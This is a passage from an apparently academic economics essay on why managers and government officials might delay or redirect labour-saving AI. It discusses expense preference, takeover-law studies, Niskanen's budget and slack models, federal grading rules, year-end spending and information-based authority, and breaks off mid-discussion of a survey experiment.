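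Companies sometimes overstaff for commercial reasons rather than to suit their managers' tastes. Williamson (1967), in *The Economics of Defense Contracting*, examined contracts under which the government repaid a company's costs and added a fixed fee. An extra engineer then cost the company nothing, and Williamson wrote that staff "may be expanded enormously". Keeping that engineer could also help the company win its next contract, because officials judged bidders partly by the people and equipment they already had, so shareholders might have approved. One could not tell from a count of surplus staff whether the managers were indulging themselves or preparing a bid.

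### When a manager would turn down a saving

The same reasoning applies to a single machine. Suppose it would remove 10 posts from a department and save the company $500,000 a year after all costs. The head of the department receives a bonus of 1% of the saving, or $5,000. She loses 10 subordinates, so she comes out behind if each post is worth more than $500 a year to her. In general, she refuses when

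n × v > b × s

where n is the number of posts lost, v is the yearly value of a post to the manager, b is her share of the saving and s is the saving itself. The company loses $500,000 a year because of a preference that may be worth only a little over $5,000 to the person who has it.

Her choice depends heavily on the size of the bonus. At 5% of the saving she gets $25,000 and would refuse the machine only if each post were worth more than $2,500 to her. At 10% that threshold rises to $5,000 per post. With no bonus, she would refuse if she valued the posts at all. If the posts bring her no pay, rank or other benefit, she accepts the machine for any bonus above zero.

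Companies often pay a one-time bonus for permanent staff cuts. If she receives $5,000 in the first year only and expects to stay for five, the break-even value falls to $100 per post per year. But suppose turning down the machine raises her chance of dismissal by five percentage points, and her job is worth $100,000 more to her than the next best one she could get. That risk costs her $5,000 on average, as much as the bonus, so the break-even value in the first year doubles to $1,000 per post.

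Pay scales with thresholds can lead a manager to accept some staff cuts and then resist one more. Suppose losing a tenth post would drop her into a lower pay band, costing her $8,000 a year, and the posts don't otherwise matter to her. She would give up nine posts for a $4,500 bonus but resist losing the tenth, which would add only $500 to the bonus. Her superiors would see a manager who cooperated with automation and then stopped for no apparent reason.

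A manager may also value a post for reasons other than a taste for power. She may want spare people in case of illness, or in case her superiors order a 10% cut next year. She may dread telling ten colleagues that they have lost their jobs. Any of these reasons could easily be worth $500 a year to her and lead to the same refusal. She might gladly accept the machine if she could keep the ten people for other work, although some companies now tie new posts to the use of AI, which makes it riskier to give one up.

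### Whether pay and grade follow staff numbers

Economists have known for decades that chief executives of large companies earn more than those of small ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems that managers gain from a larger staff, because size in these comparisons usually means sales or market value. A company that replaces half its staff with software and sells as much as before is no smaller by either measure. Large companies may also pay more because they compete for the most capable people.

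For managers lower down, the rules for grading jobs matter more. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel policy for the federal civil service, has published unusually detailed rules. OPM's *General Schedule Supervisory Guide* (1998) uses six factors to grade supervisors' jobs from GS-5 to GS-15, and the Defense Department's supplement for its own staff (DoD, 2025) uses the same six. Each job gets points on every factor, and the total determines the grade.

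| Factor | Points available |
|---|---|
| Scope and effect of the programme | 175–900 |
| Rank of the person the supervisor reports to | 100–350 |
| Authority over plans, money and people | 450–900 |
| Contacts inside and outside the agency | 55–225 |
| Difficulty of the work directed | 75–1,030 |
| Coordination and other conditions | 310–1,325 |

None of the six is a count of subordinates, though OPM apparently once used such a count. According to *The General Schedule Supervisory Guide in Federal Agencies*, a Graduate School USA training course for federal employees, the current guide, unlike its predecessor, does not base the grade on the number of people supervised.

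Under the current rules, a supervisor can even gain by losing staff. OPM scores the difficulty of a unit's work by the highest grade of work that fills at least 25% of its hours. Suppose an office has 16 claims clerks at GS-5 and 4 analysts at GS-11, all working the same hours. The analysts do only 20% of the work, so the supervisor gets 340 points for directing GS-5 work. Software then replaces eight of the clerks. The analysts now do a third of the remaining work, and if their analysis is part of the office's main business, the supervisor gets 800 points for directing GS-11 work. The extra 460 points are enough to raise a supervisor below the top grade by at least one grade, even though the office has lost 40% of its staff.

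If AI later replaced the analysts, the supervisor would drop back to 340 points. So a supervisor worried about their grade would welcome software that does routine clerical work and resist software that does skilled analysis, even if the analysis software removed fewer jobs.

OPM also rewards some involvement in automation. At the second-highest level of the last factor, the areas in which a supervisor might make major recommendations include the "introduction of labor saving devices". A supervisor whose staff need constant retraining because of new technology can also count that towards a higher score.

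Staff numbers do matter at certain thresholds. The guide applies only if supervision takes up at least a quarter of a person's time, and a very small unit may not need that much. Some points depend on directing other supervisors who each have a substantial workload, so removing a layer of management can lower the grade of the person above it. The clearest threshold is for work leaders, who coordinate a team but have less authority than supervisors. Graduate School USA's *The General Schedule Leader Grade Evaluation Guide* explains that they must lead at least three employees. A leader with exactly three has a good reason to protect all of them, but gains nothing under this requirement from a fourth.

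Grading rules do not show how personnel officers apply them. A large unit often has a wider programme and more layers, and its size alone may impress an official. Still, a federal supervisor who blocks a machine only to protect a grade may well have misread the rules. Another theory is that the heads of government bureaus want larger budgets, which need not mean larger staffs.

### Banks with little competition

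If Williamson was right, surplus staff should be most common where managers can spend freely because they face few competitors or their owners don't watch them closely. Regulated banks were a natural test, since regulators protected existing banks by restricting the opening of new ones. Franklin Edwards reported in 1977 that banks in less competitive markets spent more on staff, as Williamson's idea of expense preference would predict. In 1980 Timothy Hannan and Ferdinand Mavinga compared banks run by their owners with banks run by managers, and found the extra spending where managers were in control and competition was weak.

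These results fit the theory, but they have other possible explanations. A bank that could not legally offer savers a higher interest rate might have hired more tellers to attract them with better service. Manager-run banks may also differ from owner-run banks in ways unrelated to managers' tastes. Economists needed a case in which managers' jobs suddenly became more secure for reasons unconnected with their own company.

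### What managers did when takeovers became harder

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, studied the "business combination" laws against takeovers that thirty American states passed between 1985 and 1991. Under these laws, a raider who had bought a large stake in a company could not merge with it or sell off its assets for three to five years unless the board had agreed in advance. Raiders often paid for a takeover by selling parts of the target, so the laws gave managers something close to a veto.

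Each law covered companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two factories in New York, one belonging to a Delaware company and the other to a California company, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. Both factories faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware company's managers gained protection. Bertrand and Mullainathan used census records of about 1,000 American manufacturing companies from 1976 to 1995.

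| Outcome | Change after a law |
|---|---|
| Factory workers' wages | up about 1% |
| Head-office wages | up about 4% |
| Head-office staff | up about 8–11% |
| Yearly chance of closing or selling a plant | down about 2 points, from about 9% |
| Yearly chance of building or buying a plant | down about 2 points, from about 6.5% |
| Number of plants, factory employment and output | no clear change |
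| Capital spending in existing plants | no clear change |
| Return on capital | down about 0.8 points, from about 21% |

These managers used their new freedom to build and buy fewer plants, and they also closed fewer. An empire builder, a manager who wants the largest possible organisation, would have built or bought more. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager wants a quiet life, a phrase from the British economist John Hicks, who wrote in 1935 that a quiet life is the best of all monopoly profits. A manager who closes a plant has to lay off workers and argue with unions, and one who opens a plant has to find a good project and may upset colleagues. Higher wages may have been another way to avoid conflict.

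Head offices were the exception, and Bertrand and Mullainathan described their growth as the only active empire building they found. This matters here because clerks and administrators are the people Parkinson wrote about, and AI could now do much of their work. But it is one of the weaker results. The head-office records covered only four years and did not give the offices' locations, so local economic conditions could have affected the figures. Adjusted for company sales, the increase was about 8%, with a margin of error that just included zero.

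The same economists had found earlier that chief executives' pay also rose in the protected companies, even though the companies had not grown. It rose more where no large shareholder sat on the board. If top managers can raise their pay when nobody is watching closely, they don't need a larger staff to justify it.

The laws were an imperfect test. One study of the period up to 1988 found that takeover attempts rose 48% less in states with such laws than elsewhere, while another, published in 1995, found little effect on the number of takeovers. The rise in factory wages became statistically insignificant when Bertrand and Mullainathan looked only at companies from states that eventually passed a law. The falls in plant openings and closures, which are the results that count most against empire building, held up in that comparison.

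A manager who wants a quiet life may still put off adopting AI, because installing a system that removes jobs means redesigning the work, dismissing people and dealing with their complaints. But this manager is not trying to enlarge the department. The managers in Merritt and colleagues' experiment who pulled back on both AI and staffing would fit this description.

An executive could win over an empire builder by promising that the department will keep the posts the new system frees. That promise would do little to persuade a manager who wants a quiet life, because he would still have to run a reorganisation. He might prefer a team of specialists to install the system, or permission to shrink the department slowly as people leave.

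Protected managers kept capital spending in their existing plants about the same, which is some evidence against the idea that comfortable managers reject new machinery. But the figures do not separate labour-saving machines from other equipment, and productivity fell after the laws.

### Competition, takeovers and shares

A company that overspends on staff can survive more easily if its competitors are weak. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, studied the same takeover laws and divided companies by how much competition they faced. Where competition was weak, wages and overhead costs rose after the laws and performance dropped significantly. They found no significant effect on performance in competitive industries. They, too, interpreted the results as evidence that managers prefer a quiet life.

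This limits where managers' preference for a larger staff could delay AI for long. A supermarket chain that keeps surplus buyers and planners will lose money to a rival that doesn't. A regulated utility faces less of this risk. *Managerial Discretion and Public Utility Regulation* applies Williamson's model to that case and argues that managers in regulated industries have more opportunity for discretionary spending. Government departments have no competitors in the ordinary sense.

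Takeovers discipline managers more harshly, and economists have disagreed about whether this is good. Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (1988) that some of a raider's profit may come from workers. In one hypothetical case, a raider takes over an airline, cuts wages by 30% and lays off a tenth of the workforce. The share price could rise without the airline becoming more efficient. On this view, a manager who protects staff may be keeping a promise that encouraged them to learn the company's ways, and breaking it could harm the company later. The argument is reasonable, but it suggests that productivity should have held steady or improved once the law protected managers from raiders. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that productivity fell, with the largest decline two or more years after the law.

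Companies can also pay managers in shares, so that the managers gain when profits rise. Some evidence suggests that this restrains empire builders. A 1989 study of acquisitions, which Bertrand and Mullainathan discuss, found that share prices reacted worst to a takeover bid when the bidding company's managers owned few of its shares. Investors seem to have suspected that those managers wanted a larger company for its own sake. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that companies making acquisitions are more likely than usual to be run by empire builders, so the study's result need not contradict their finding about the average manager.

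Shares give the most senior managers the strongest incentive to save the company money. A chief executive who owns 5% of the company in the earlier example would gain $25,000 a year from the machine. However, a survey of large American companies found that nine out of ten chief executives owned less than that. A department head with 0.01% would gain $50, or $5 for each post lost. She has almost no reason to care about the saving unless her boss notices and rewards it.

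## Budgets in government and what a cheaper method does to them

A company can give its department heads shares or a bonus, but the head of a government bureau can seldom take home any of what the bureau saves. The treasury also usually reclaims money left over at the end of the year. In the 1960s the American economist William Niskanen proposed that officials in that position instead try to get the largest possible total budget, an assumption now known as budget maximisation.

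Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, listed what a senior official might want: salary, perquisites, reputation, power, patronage, and an easier time running the bureau or changing it. He did not list the number of staff. He contended that everything on the list grows with the budget, even for officials who care little about money and want to make changes in the public interest. He remarked that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had substantially increased their bureaus' budgets.

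### One seller and one buyer

A bureau offers its sponsor, usually a legislature, a year's work for a year's budget, rather than selling its output by the unit as a baker sells loaves. Niskanen treated that offer as all or nothing. In his model, the officials know what the work costs, while the legislators know only what it is worth to them, so the officials can ask for almost the full value of the work. The legislators accept because they would otherwise get none of it, and they end up hardly better off than if the bureau did not exist.

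Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, restated the algebra in a convenient form. (Niskanen's own article has b/2 where they write b.) The most that the legislature would pay for an output Q is

B = aQ − bQ²

Here a is roughly what the first unit is worth, and b determines how quickly further units lose value. The lowest cost of producing that output is

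C = cQ + dQ²

where c is roughly the cost of the first unit and d determines how quickly costs rise as the bureau does more.

The head of the bureau wants the largest B that still covers C. The budget peaks where one more unit adds nothing to the total value, at Q = a/2b. If the peak budget covers the cost, the head stops there. Otherwise the head expands until the money runs out, which happens where B = C. Dividing both sides by Q gives a − bQ = c + dQ, so

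Q = (a − c)/(b + d)

The bureau's output is the smaller of these two quantities.

The public would do best if the bureau stopped where the last unit is worth what it costs, so that a − 2bQ = c + 2dQ. That gives Q = (a − c)/2(b + d), which is half of what the bureau produces when cost is the limit. Niskanen wrote that an efficiency study would find no wasted resources in the cost-limited bureau, because it does too much work but doesn't do it expensively. By contrast, a bureau at its peak budget can have plenty of "fat", and its officials have no reason to help an analyst find it.

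### Software for the inspection office

Suppose an office inspects restaurants. Let Q be the number of inspections a year, in thousands, with money in thousands of dollars, and let a = 200, b = 1 and d = 0. The first inspections are worth about $200 each to the legislature, and the value of one more falls by $2 for every thousand already done. An employee costs $100,000 a year, and a thousand inspections take one and a half employees a year, so each inspection costs $150.

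With c = 150, the office's budget would peak at 100,000 inspections, but the budget covers costs only up to 50,000. The office therefore carries out 50,000 inspections, with a budget of $7.5 million and 75 staff. The efficient number is 25,000. The last inspections are worth $100 each and cost $150, and the office covers the loss with what the legislature overpays for the early ones.

Now a supplier offers software that plans the inspectors' routes and drafts their reports, cutting the cost of an inspection to $120. The effect on staff depends on how much of the saving comes from labour and whether the legislature lets the office grow.

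| Case | Inspections | Budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 50,000 | $7.5m | 75 |
| Software, 0.9 staff per thousand inspections | 80,000 | $9.6m | 72 |
| Software, 1.0 staff per thousand inspections | 80,000 | $9.6m | 80 |
| Software, 0.9 staff per thousand, inspections held at 50,000 | 50,000 | $6.0m | 45 |

If the office can expand, its budget rises by 28%. A head who wants a large budget welcomes the software whether the staff falls to 72 or rises to 80. A head who wants a large staff refuses it in the first case and accepts it in the second. The break-even point is just under 0.94 employees per thousand inspections. These two motives, often treated as one under the name "empire building", can therefore lead to opposite decisions about the same software.

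The software also changes who receives the money. At 0.9 staff per thousand inspections, the payroll falls from $7.5 million to $7.2 million and the supplier collects $2.4 million a year. Niskanen expected a bureau's suppliers to help its officials promote demand for its work. A software company would be well placed to do this, and the head of the office might be more willing to cooperate with it than the inspectors' union would be.

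The head favors cost reductions only up to a point. Once the cost of an inspection falls to $100, the office can afford the 100,000 inspections that bring the peak budget of $10 million. If a later version reduces the cost to $80, the same inspections cost $8 million, but the budget stays at $10 million. The remaining $2 million is slack, the part of a budget above the lowest cost of producing the output. A head who cares only about the total budget gains nothing from this second saving.

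Niskanen concluded that new bureaus, and those whose costs have risen for outside reasons, would be very cost conscious, while older bureaus or those facing a surge in demand "couldn't care less". He thought this explained why, as the economist Gordon Tullock had observed, bureaus both try to reduce costs and waste huge amounts. A large department with many products could do both at once. It would look for savings where money limits its output, and let costs rise to use up the budget where the legislature funds it generously. Two divisions of the same ministry could thus treat the same software differently, even if neither head cared how many people worked there.

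### When the legislature keeps the saving

The last row of the table describes an office that cannot grow. A pension office, for example, has only as many claims to process as there are claimants. If the legislature notices the cheaper method and reduces the budget to match, the head loses $1.5 million and 30 posts, so both kinds of empire builder would refuse the method. This is probably the more common case, because officials do not choose the volume of much of the work that governments might give to AI, such as checking tax returns and answering letters.

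Niskanen proposed that, for a given output, the salaries of the top 5% of a bureau's staff should fall as its budget rises. Like a company bonus for savings, this would give the head of the office in the last row higher pay to weigh against the loss of 30 posts. Niskanen acknowledged that the scheme requires a good measure of output. Without one, a head could earn the reward by cutting the budget and processing claims badly.

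Secure jobs create another obstacle. Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, points out that a bureau that cannot dismiss its staff has, in effect, a resource it cannot sell when it needs less of it. Suppose the office in the last row has to keep all 75 employees until they retire or resign. It still pays them $7.5 million and also pays $1.5 million for the software, so a method that ought to save 20% raises the bill by 20%, and the head of the office may turn it down for that reason.

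Miller and Moe object to the all-or-nothing bargain in Niskanen's model, in which the legislature reveals the most it would pay for every level of output and then lets the official choose. They call this irrational, since the legislature doesn't even try to get a good deal. Niskanen's defence was that a committee oversees each bureau, its members tend to want more of the bureau's work than other legislators do, and the full legislature can only accept or reject what the committee proposes. Miller and Moe reply that research on budgeting had described appropriations committees as frugal. They also think that if committees do behave as Niskanen supposed, the legislature deserves most of the blame for oversized government.

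In their own model, a committee representative of the whole legislature pays a flat price for each unit. The committee can either tell the bureau how much it would buy at each price, or conceal this and make the bureau state its costs first. When an inspection costs $150, the committee buys the efficient 25,000 inspections for $3.75 million either way. The first software then raises the inspection office's budget to $4.8 million, so the office's head still has a reason to want it.

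The two committees get different results when an inspection already costs $100 and new software would reduce that to $80. If the committee has revealed its demand, the head goes on charging $100. The committee buys 50,000 inspections for $5 million, of which $1 million is slack. If the committee has concealed its demand, the head cannot tell which exaggeration would help, and in Miller and Moe's analysis the best reply is to state the true cost. The committee then buys 60,000 inspections at $80 each, and the budget falls to $4.8 million. Concealing demand gets the public more inspections for less money, but it also gives a head who wants a large budget a reason to keep quiet about the software.

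### Whether cheaper services get bigger budgets

In that last case the budget fell because the price dropped by 20% and the committee bought only 20% more. Economists call this response the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought for each 1% change in price. A cheaper method raises spending if the elasticity is above one and lowers it if the elasticity is below one. In Niskanen's model the bureau always operates where elasticity is one or higher, because otherwise its head could get a larger budget by doing less.

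According to Conybeare, a 1981 survey by the economist Thomas McGuire found three studies with a total of 19 estimates of the price elasticity of demand, only 6 of which were above one. For most of the services studied, then, a cheaper method would not have increased the budget and would probably have reduced it. The exceptions in the wider literature included health and hospitals, municipal courts, and recreation in small communities.

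Niskanen still defended his position in *A Reassessment* (1996), where he called the estimates mixed but broadly favourable. He cites a 1972 study of state and local spending by Thomas Borcherding and Robert Deacon as support, while Conybeare cites it as evidence against. Most of these studies concern local government, where McGuire thought that elected sponsors know more and interfere more than they do in Washington, so they cannot establish how Congress would respond to a cheaper federal agency. They do suggest that the inspection office's growth is a special case and that the heads of many ordinary local services have a financial reason to be wary of savings.

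The evidence Niskanen considered strongest concerns bargaining. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal studied school districts in Oregon and New York, where school boards propose a budget and voters either accept it or fall back on an existing one. In districts where the fallback was too small to keep the schools open, spending per pupil was about 15% higher than where it was sufficient. Whoever proposes the budget can evidently get more money from voters who dread the alternative. The result does not show why the boards wanted the money. They may have wanted larger staffs or bigger budgets for their own sake, or they may have thought children needed more teachers.

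Romer and Rosenthal's work also persuaded Niskanen that he had been wrong to assume that bureaus bargain over their entire budget. He had worked as a budget official and knew that negotiations normally start from last year's figure. Visibly saving money is therefore risky for the person who does it, since a lower budget this year can become the starting point for the next.

### Slack in place of size

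In *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the economist David Friedman objects to the assumption that officials want the largest possible budget. He imagines two officials. Abe has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, which leaves $100,000 for himself, his secretary and the rent. Bernie has $1 million and no duties. Almost anyone would rather be Bernie. Friedman concludes that officials want the surplus over the cost of the work, and asks whether anyone else has made the same correction.

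Migué and Bélanger's *Toward a general theory of managerial discretion* (1974) assumes that officials try to maximise slack, which it calls the discretionary budget. An official cannot legally pocket this money, and if it appears as a surplus, the sponsor will probably claim it. Conybeare explains that the official can keep it only by turning it into costs, such as shorter hours, perquisites or unneeded staff.

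A head who wants slack still cares about costs once the budget peaks, because every dollar saved on the work is another dollar to spend freely. Before the software, such a head would run the inspection office at 25,000 inspections, with a budget of $4.375 million, costs of $3.75 million and slack of $625,000. With the software, the office would do 40,000 inspections and the slack would rise to $1.6 million.

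Suppose the head spends all of it on surplus staff at $100,000 each. The office grows from about 44 people, including 6 surplus staff, to 52, including 16 surplus staff. The staff has grown by almost a fifth even though the software has reduced the labour in each inspection by 40%. An official like this would buy labour-saving software eagerly but would be very reluctant to let anyone measure what it saved. An outsider who saw a new system and a growing payroll might conclude that the software had failed.

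By 1996 Niskanen had abandoned budget maximisation entirely in favour of the discretionary budget, partly because, in his experience, bureaus produced inefficiently much more often than his first model allowed. He also suspected that his years as a defence analyst had misled him, because military officers can win promotion only within their own service and so have an unusual interest in its growth, while civilians can move to other agencies. Finally, he cited evidence that officials' pay is only weakly related to their bureaus' budgets.

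In his revised account, officials share the slack with the politicians who oversee them. Part of it pays for extra staff, equipment and office comforts. The rest benefits the politicians, for example through jobs and contracts in particular places, and in return they don't scrutinize the officials too closely. Surplus posts in a regional office may therefore exist because a legislator wants them there. The office's manager might gladly replace them with software if the legislator allowed it.

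Niskanen also included another type of official, whom Anthony Downs, another economist of bureaucracy, had named the zealot. A zealot is devoted to the bureau's work and wants to cut waste so that the bureau can do more of that work. Such an official would likely champion good AI software. Niskanen considered himself a zealot for efficiency and thought that zealots usually lose.

Later research gives some support to the idea that officials seek slack, but proves little. In *Bureaucracy, inefficiency, and time*, Wyckoff (1990) predicted that modern American federal bureaus would seek slack, but he deduced this from a model in which rising incomes make slack more attractive than a larger budget, and did not measure it. In *Empirical Evaluation of Bureaucratic Models of Inefficiency*, Duncombe, Miner and Ruggiero (1997) tested such models using techniques for measuring efficiency, and found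 evidence for some of their implications. Slack is hard to study because officials conceal it. Niskanen admitted that he did not know how to test how much of the waste was due to officials and how much to politicians.

### Too many machines or too many people

Officials with money to spare might spend it on equipment as easily as on people. De Alessi's *Implications of Property Rights for Government Investment Choices* (1969) is the usual source for the prediction that government bureaus will use too much capital, meaning buildings, machines and other lasting equipment. Niskanen adopted the prediction, and the publisher's summary of his 1971 book lists using "too much capital" among the faults of most bureaus.

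Conybeare gives two reasons why this might happen. An official who wants to spend a lot now will prefer methods with a high purchase price and low running costs. Officials also tend to judge investments at an interest rate below the market's, which makes distant benefits look larger. A machine that costs $1 million and saves $1.08 million one year later looks worth buying at an interest rate of 5% but not at 10%.

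But there are also reasons to expect the opposite. Officials can use jobs for patronage, and they may earn more if they supervise more people. William Orzechowski found in 1977 that public universities in Virginia used less capital in proportion to labour than private ones. The study covered one state and one kind of institution, and the public universities may have bought fewer machines because they were poorer or taught different subjects. Conybeare judged the overall evidence inconclusive, and suggested that officials might face a conflict between a quick gain from buying equipment and a slower one from building up a staff.

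De Alessi's argument applies only partly to AI software. A ministry that builds its own data centre makes the large early purchase he had in mind. But a ministry that pays a supplier every month for each user takes on a running cost, like a salary, and the official cannot spend several years' money at once. Whether an official prefers AI to people may therefore depend partly on how the supplier charges.

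### Pay, preferences and small prestigious units

*Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat* (Johnson and Libecap, 1989) provided the pay evidence that helped to change Niskanen's mind. Johnson and Libecap estimated how an agency's growth affected salaries in a random sample of white-collar employees of the American federal government, and found no significant positive relationship. Civil service rules shielded most employees from both increases and cuts in their agency's staffing or budget. This agrees with OPM's grading guide, which gives supervisors no points for the mere number of people below them.

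Most white-collar employees do not run anything, so a sample of them could miss a benefit that goes only to the few at the top. A larger agency may also bring prestige or a better job later. Still, the finding removes the simplest motive most officials would have for wanting their agency to grow. It also weakens their motive to resist cuts, since people whose pay does not depend on their agency's growth should be fairly calm about shrinkage as long as the rules protect their jobs. The federal staff cuts that began in 2025 have made that protection look less dependable.

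*The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat* (2002) compared the stated spending preferences of the public with those of the Senior Executive Service, the highest career rank in the American federal government. The executives preferred less spending than the public did in most broad categories, even in areas their own departments were responsible for. It is easy to want less than the public does, because people answering surveys can ask for more of everything without paying for it. An executive might also favour lower spending on transport in general while fighting for their own transport office. Still, this result would be surprising if officials wanted larger budgets above all else.

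In 1991 the British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued instead that senior officials care most about the status and quality of their work. They like advising ministers and find managing large routine operations dull. When politicians demand cuts, these officials can reorganise their departments, contract work out or move it into separate agencies, and keep a small unit close to power for themselves. Dunleavy called this bureau-shaping. It would explain why senior British officials in the 1980s accepted budget cuts and losing large parts of their departments.

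An official of this kind has little reason to protect a thousand clerks. He might hand their work to AI as readily as to an outside agency, as long as he kept the policy advice. He would be much less comfortable with software that drafted briefings for the minister.

Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, tested Dunleavy's theory on the Next Steps agencies, which the British government began to create in 1988 to run services separately from the ministries. For a study of four departments, they interviewed 77 senior civil servants, 51 of them retired, between 1996 and 1998. If the theory was right, these officials should have disliked management, encouraged the agencies, and ended up with more time for policy.

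The interviews did not support this very well. Some of the officials enjoyed management. One very senior civil servant rejected the distinction between policy work and management, and said that managing the making of policy was the hardest management task. Officials several grades below the head of a department did most of the policy work, so anyone who loved it had a reason to avoid promotion. Marsh and colleagues concluded that politicians, not civil servants, had played the main part in creating the agencies, and that senior officials had more management to do afterwards.

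Interviews are weak evidence here because few retired officials will tell a researcher that they reorganised a department to make their own jobs more pleasant. Marsh and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and quote a comment that asking businessmen to explain their decisions is about as useful as asking octogenarians to explain their longevity. The sample also over-represented the highest grades, although Dunleavy thought those officials were best placed to reshape their bureaus. The study weakens his theory as an account of who started the reform. It is more consistent with the looser idea behind the theory, that many senior officials did not regard a large department as something to defend and went along with its break-up.

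### Money that expires in September

A budget rule can distort spending on technology even when no official particularly wants more staff, slack or a bigger agency. Most American federal agencies cannot commit their annual funds after the financial year ends on 30 September. A prudent agency head holds some money back for emergencies. If none has occurred by September, the head can find something to buy or return the money, which may lead Congress to provide less next year.

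Suppose an agency has $1 million left at the end of the year, and the only project ready is software that would cost all of it but be worth $600,000 to the agency. Buying it is a bad deal for the taxpayer, but the agency gets nothing if it returns the money. If the agency could carry the money forward, its head would wait for a better project or spend a few more months on the specification.

The economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney studied year-end spending on federal contracts in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017). Agencies spent almost five times as much in the last week of the year as in an average week before then. This rush is not necessarily wasteful, since an agency may sensibly delay purchases until it knows what it can afford. So Liebman and Mahoney also examined official quality ratings for several hundred large information technology projects,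 and found that those bought in the last week had substantially lower ratings.

The Department of Justice provided a comparison because it had special authority to keep unused money for later spending on information technology. Its technology spending did not surge at the end of the year, and its late purchases were no worse than its others. One department is a small comparison group and may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the result is what one would expect if the deadline caused the damage.

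An expiring budget leads agencies to buy technology sooner, and makes what they buy more likely to be poor. An agency might buy an AI system in the last week of September, before anyone has asked the staff what they need, and find in the spring that hardly anyone uses it. An auditor could easily mistake this for managers resisting AI, even though the same managers had hurried to buy it.

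## How managers can delay or redirect a new technology

After an organisation buys an AI system, the manager of the department concerned usually has to choose the work it will do, find people to test it, judge the test and change the daily routine. A manager with a reason to keep staff therefore has several chances to delay its adoption, most of which don't require openly refusing it.

Suppose the chief operating officer of an insurance company wants AI to settle motor claims. She asks the head of claims, who manages 40 claims handlers, whether it would work. He knows how many claims are routine and she doesn't, so he can make the work sound harder than it is. If she is still interested, he can delay his approval by asking for a legal review and then a security review.

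The head of claims can also design the pilot so that the software fails. Suppose the software settles 90% of routine claims correctly but only 40% of complicated ones, and four claims in five are routine. It would get 80% right across the whole department, and the chief operating officer has said she will buy it if it reaches 75%. The head of claims makes half of the test cases complicated, explaining truthfully that those are the ones that worry him, and the software scores 65%. He could get a similar result by giving the pilot to his busiest team and allowing no time for training.

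If the pilot succeeds anyway, he can have his staff check every settlement by hand, so that the software is used but saves no work. The Harvard Business School AI Institute calls this "symbolic adoption", in which a team praises the new technology but carries on as before. Or he can redirect the project by proposing that AI summarise phone calls instead of settling claims, which gives the company an AI project to show its shareholders and leaves the department with its 40 handlers.

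An honest manager might do all of these things. Mistakes on complicated claims cost the most, new software often needs a legal review, and checking by hand is sensible in the first few months. The chief operating officer could learn something about the head of claims' motive by watching what he does once the reason for the delay is gone, for instance whether he continues the hand checks after six months without an error.

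### Formal and real authority

The chief operating officer could order the manager to install the software, but she hesitates because she depends on him to tell her whether it is a good idea. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, gave economists terms for this situation. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and depends on who has the information.

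Suppose the company has 100 possible uses for AI. The chief operating officer has time to investigate 20 of them and decides those on her own judgement. The managers below her investigate another 60, and she accepts their advice because she has no other information. The managers therefore control those 60 decisions, even though the decisions are formally hers. Nobody investigates the remaining 20, so the company does not adopt them.

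Now suppose she tries to regain control by investigating 50 cases herself. Her managers see less point in doing the work when she may overrule them, and they investigate only 40% of the other 50. She decides 50 cases and they decide 20, but the number that nobody examines rises from 20 to 30. Aghion and Tirole describe this trade-off, in which giving subordinates more real authority encourages their initiative but reduces their superior's control. AI projects can therefore stall in a closely supervised company even if nobody opposes them.

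Aghion and Tirole list several things that affect a subordinate's real authority, including an overloaded superior, an urgent decision and having more than one boss. Removing a layer of management can overload the executives above it, because they have more people reporting to them and less time to examine what each one says. The managers who survive the cut may then find it easier to obstruct the next project.

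An executive can avoid relying on a manager for information by asking another department to run the pilot, hiring a consultant or checking how often people use the software. These options take time and money, though, and a consultant may have to interview the same head of claims.

Many managers also have some formal authority over technology, which gives them more power than misleading advice does. When Merritt and colleagues asked managers in the United States and Britain who had the final say on new technology in their team, 14% said corporate leadership decided alone and 34% said it mostly decided. Another 26% said leadership and the team had an equal say, and 25% said the team decided mostly or entirely. About half of the managers therefore worked in teams with at least an equal say.

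### The football factories

In a well-documented experiment in Pakistan, employees used information to block a technology. In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), the economist David Atkin and four colleagues described a cutting method they had invented for the football makers of Sialkot. It wasted less of the artificial leather that covers the ball. They gave it to a randomly chosen group of factories, nearly all of which stood to save money, but 15 months later few were using it.

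The factories typically paid their cutters by the piece. A cutter gained nothing from saving material, and the new method slowed him down, at least at first, so he expected to earn less. Some employees misinformed the owners about the method's value. The owners had formal authority over how their factories cut leather but knew less about cutting than the cutters did.

Atkin and his colleagues then ran a second experiment among the factories that had received the method. In some, they offered one cutter and one printer a bonus of about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could use it properly. The bonus was small for the factory, but it significantly increased adoption. It may have done so both by compensating the employees and by letting the owner see the method in use.

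In the experiment, workers misled the owners to protect their wages. Merritt and colleagues cite it to support the idea that managers act as gatekeepers to technology. The experiment does show that subordinates can badly misinform the person with formal authority, and a manager could mislead an executive in the same way. But the cutters had no departments to defend, so the experiment is not evidence that managers obstruct machines to keep their staff.

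### What managers said after watching a video

Merritt and colleagues' own experiment, which used neutral, productivity and job-loss videos, addresses the question more directly. Their main results cover the 1,863 managers who answered enough questions. They draw conclusions about "middle managers", but just over half of the sample were team leaders or front-line managers, and only about 30% managed other managers or several teams.

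The video about job losses was fairly alarming. It cited an estimate that AI could automate more than half of the tasks in 46% of occupations, and a forecast by Ford's chief executive that AI would replace over half of America's white-collar jobs. It ended with a warning that adopting AI could displace roles in the viewer's own team and put people out of work. The video's effects are easier to judge as percentages of managers than as standard deviations.

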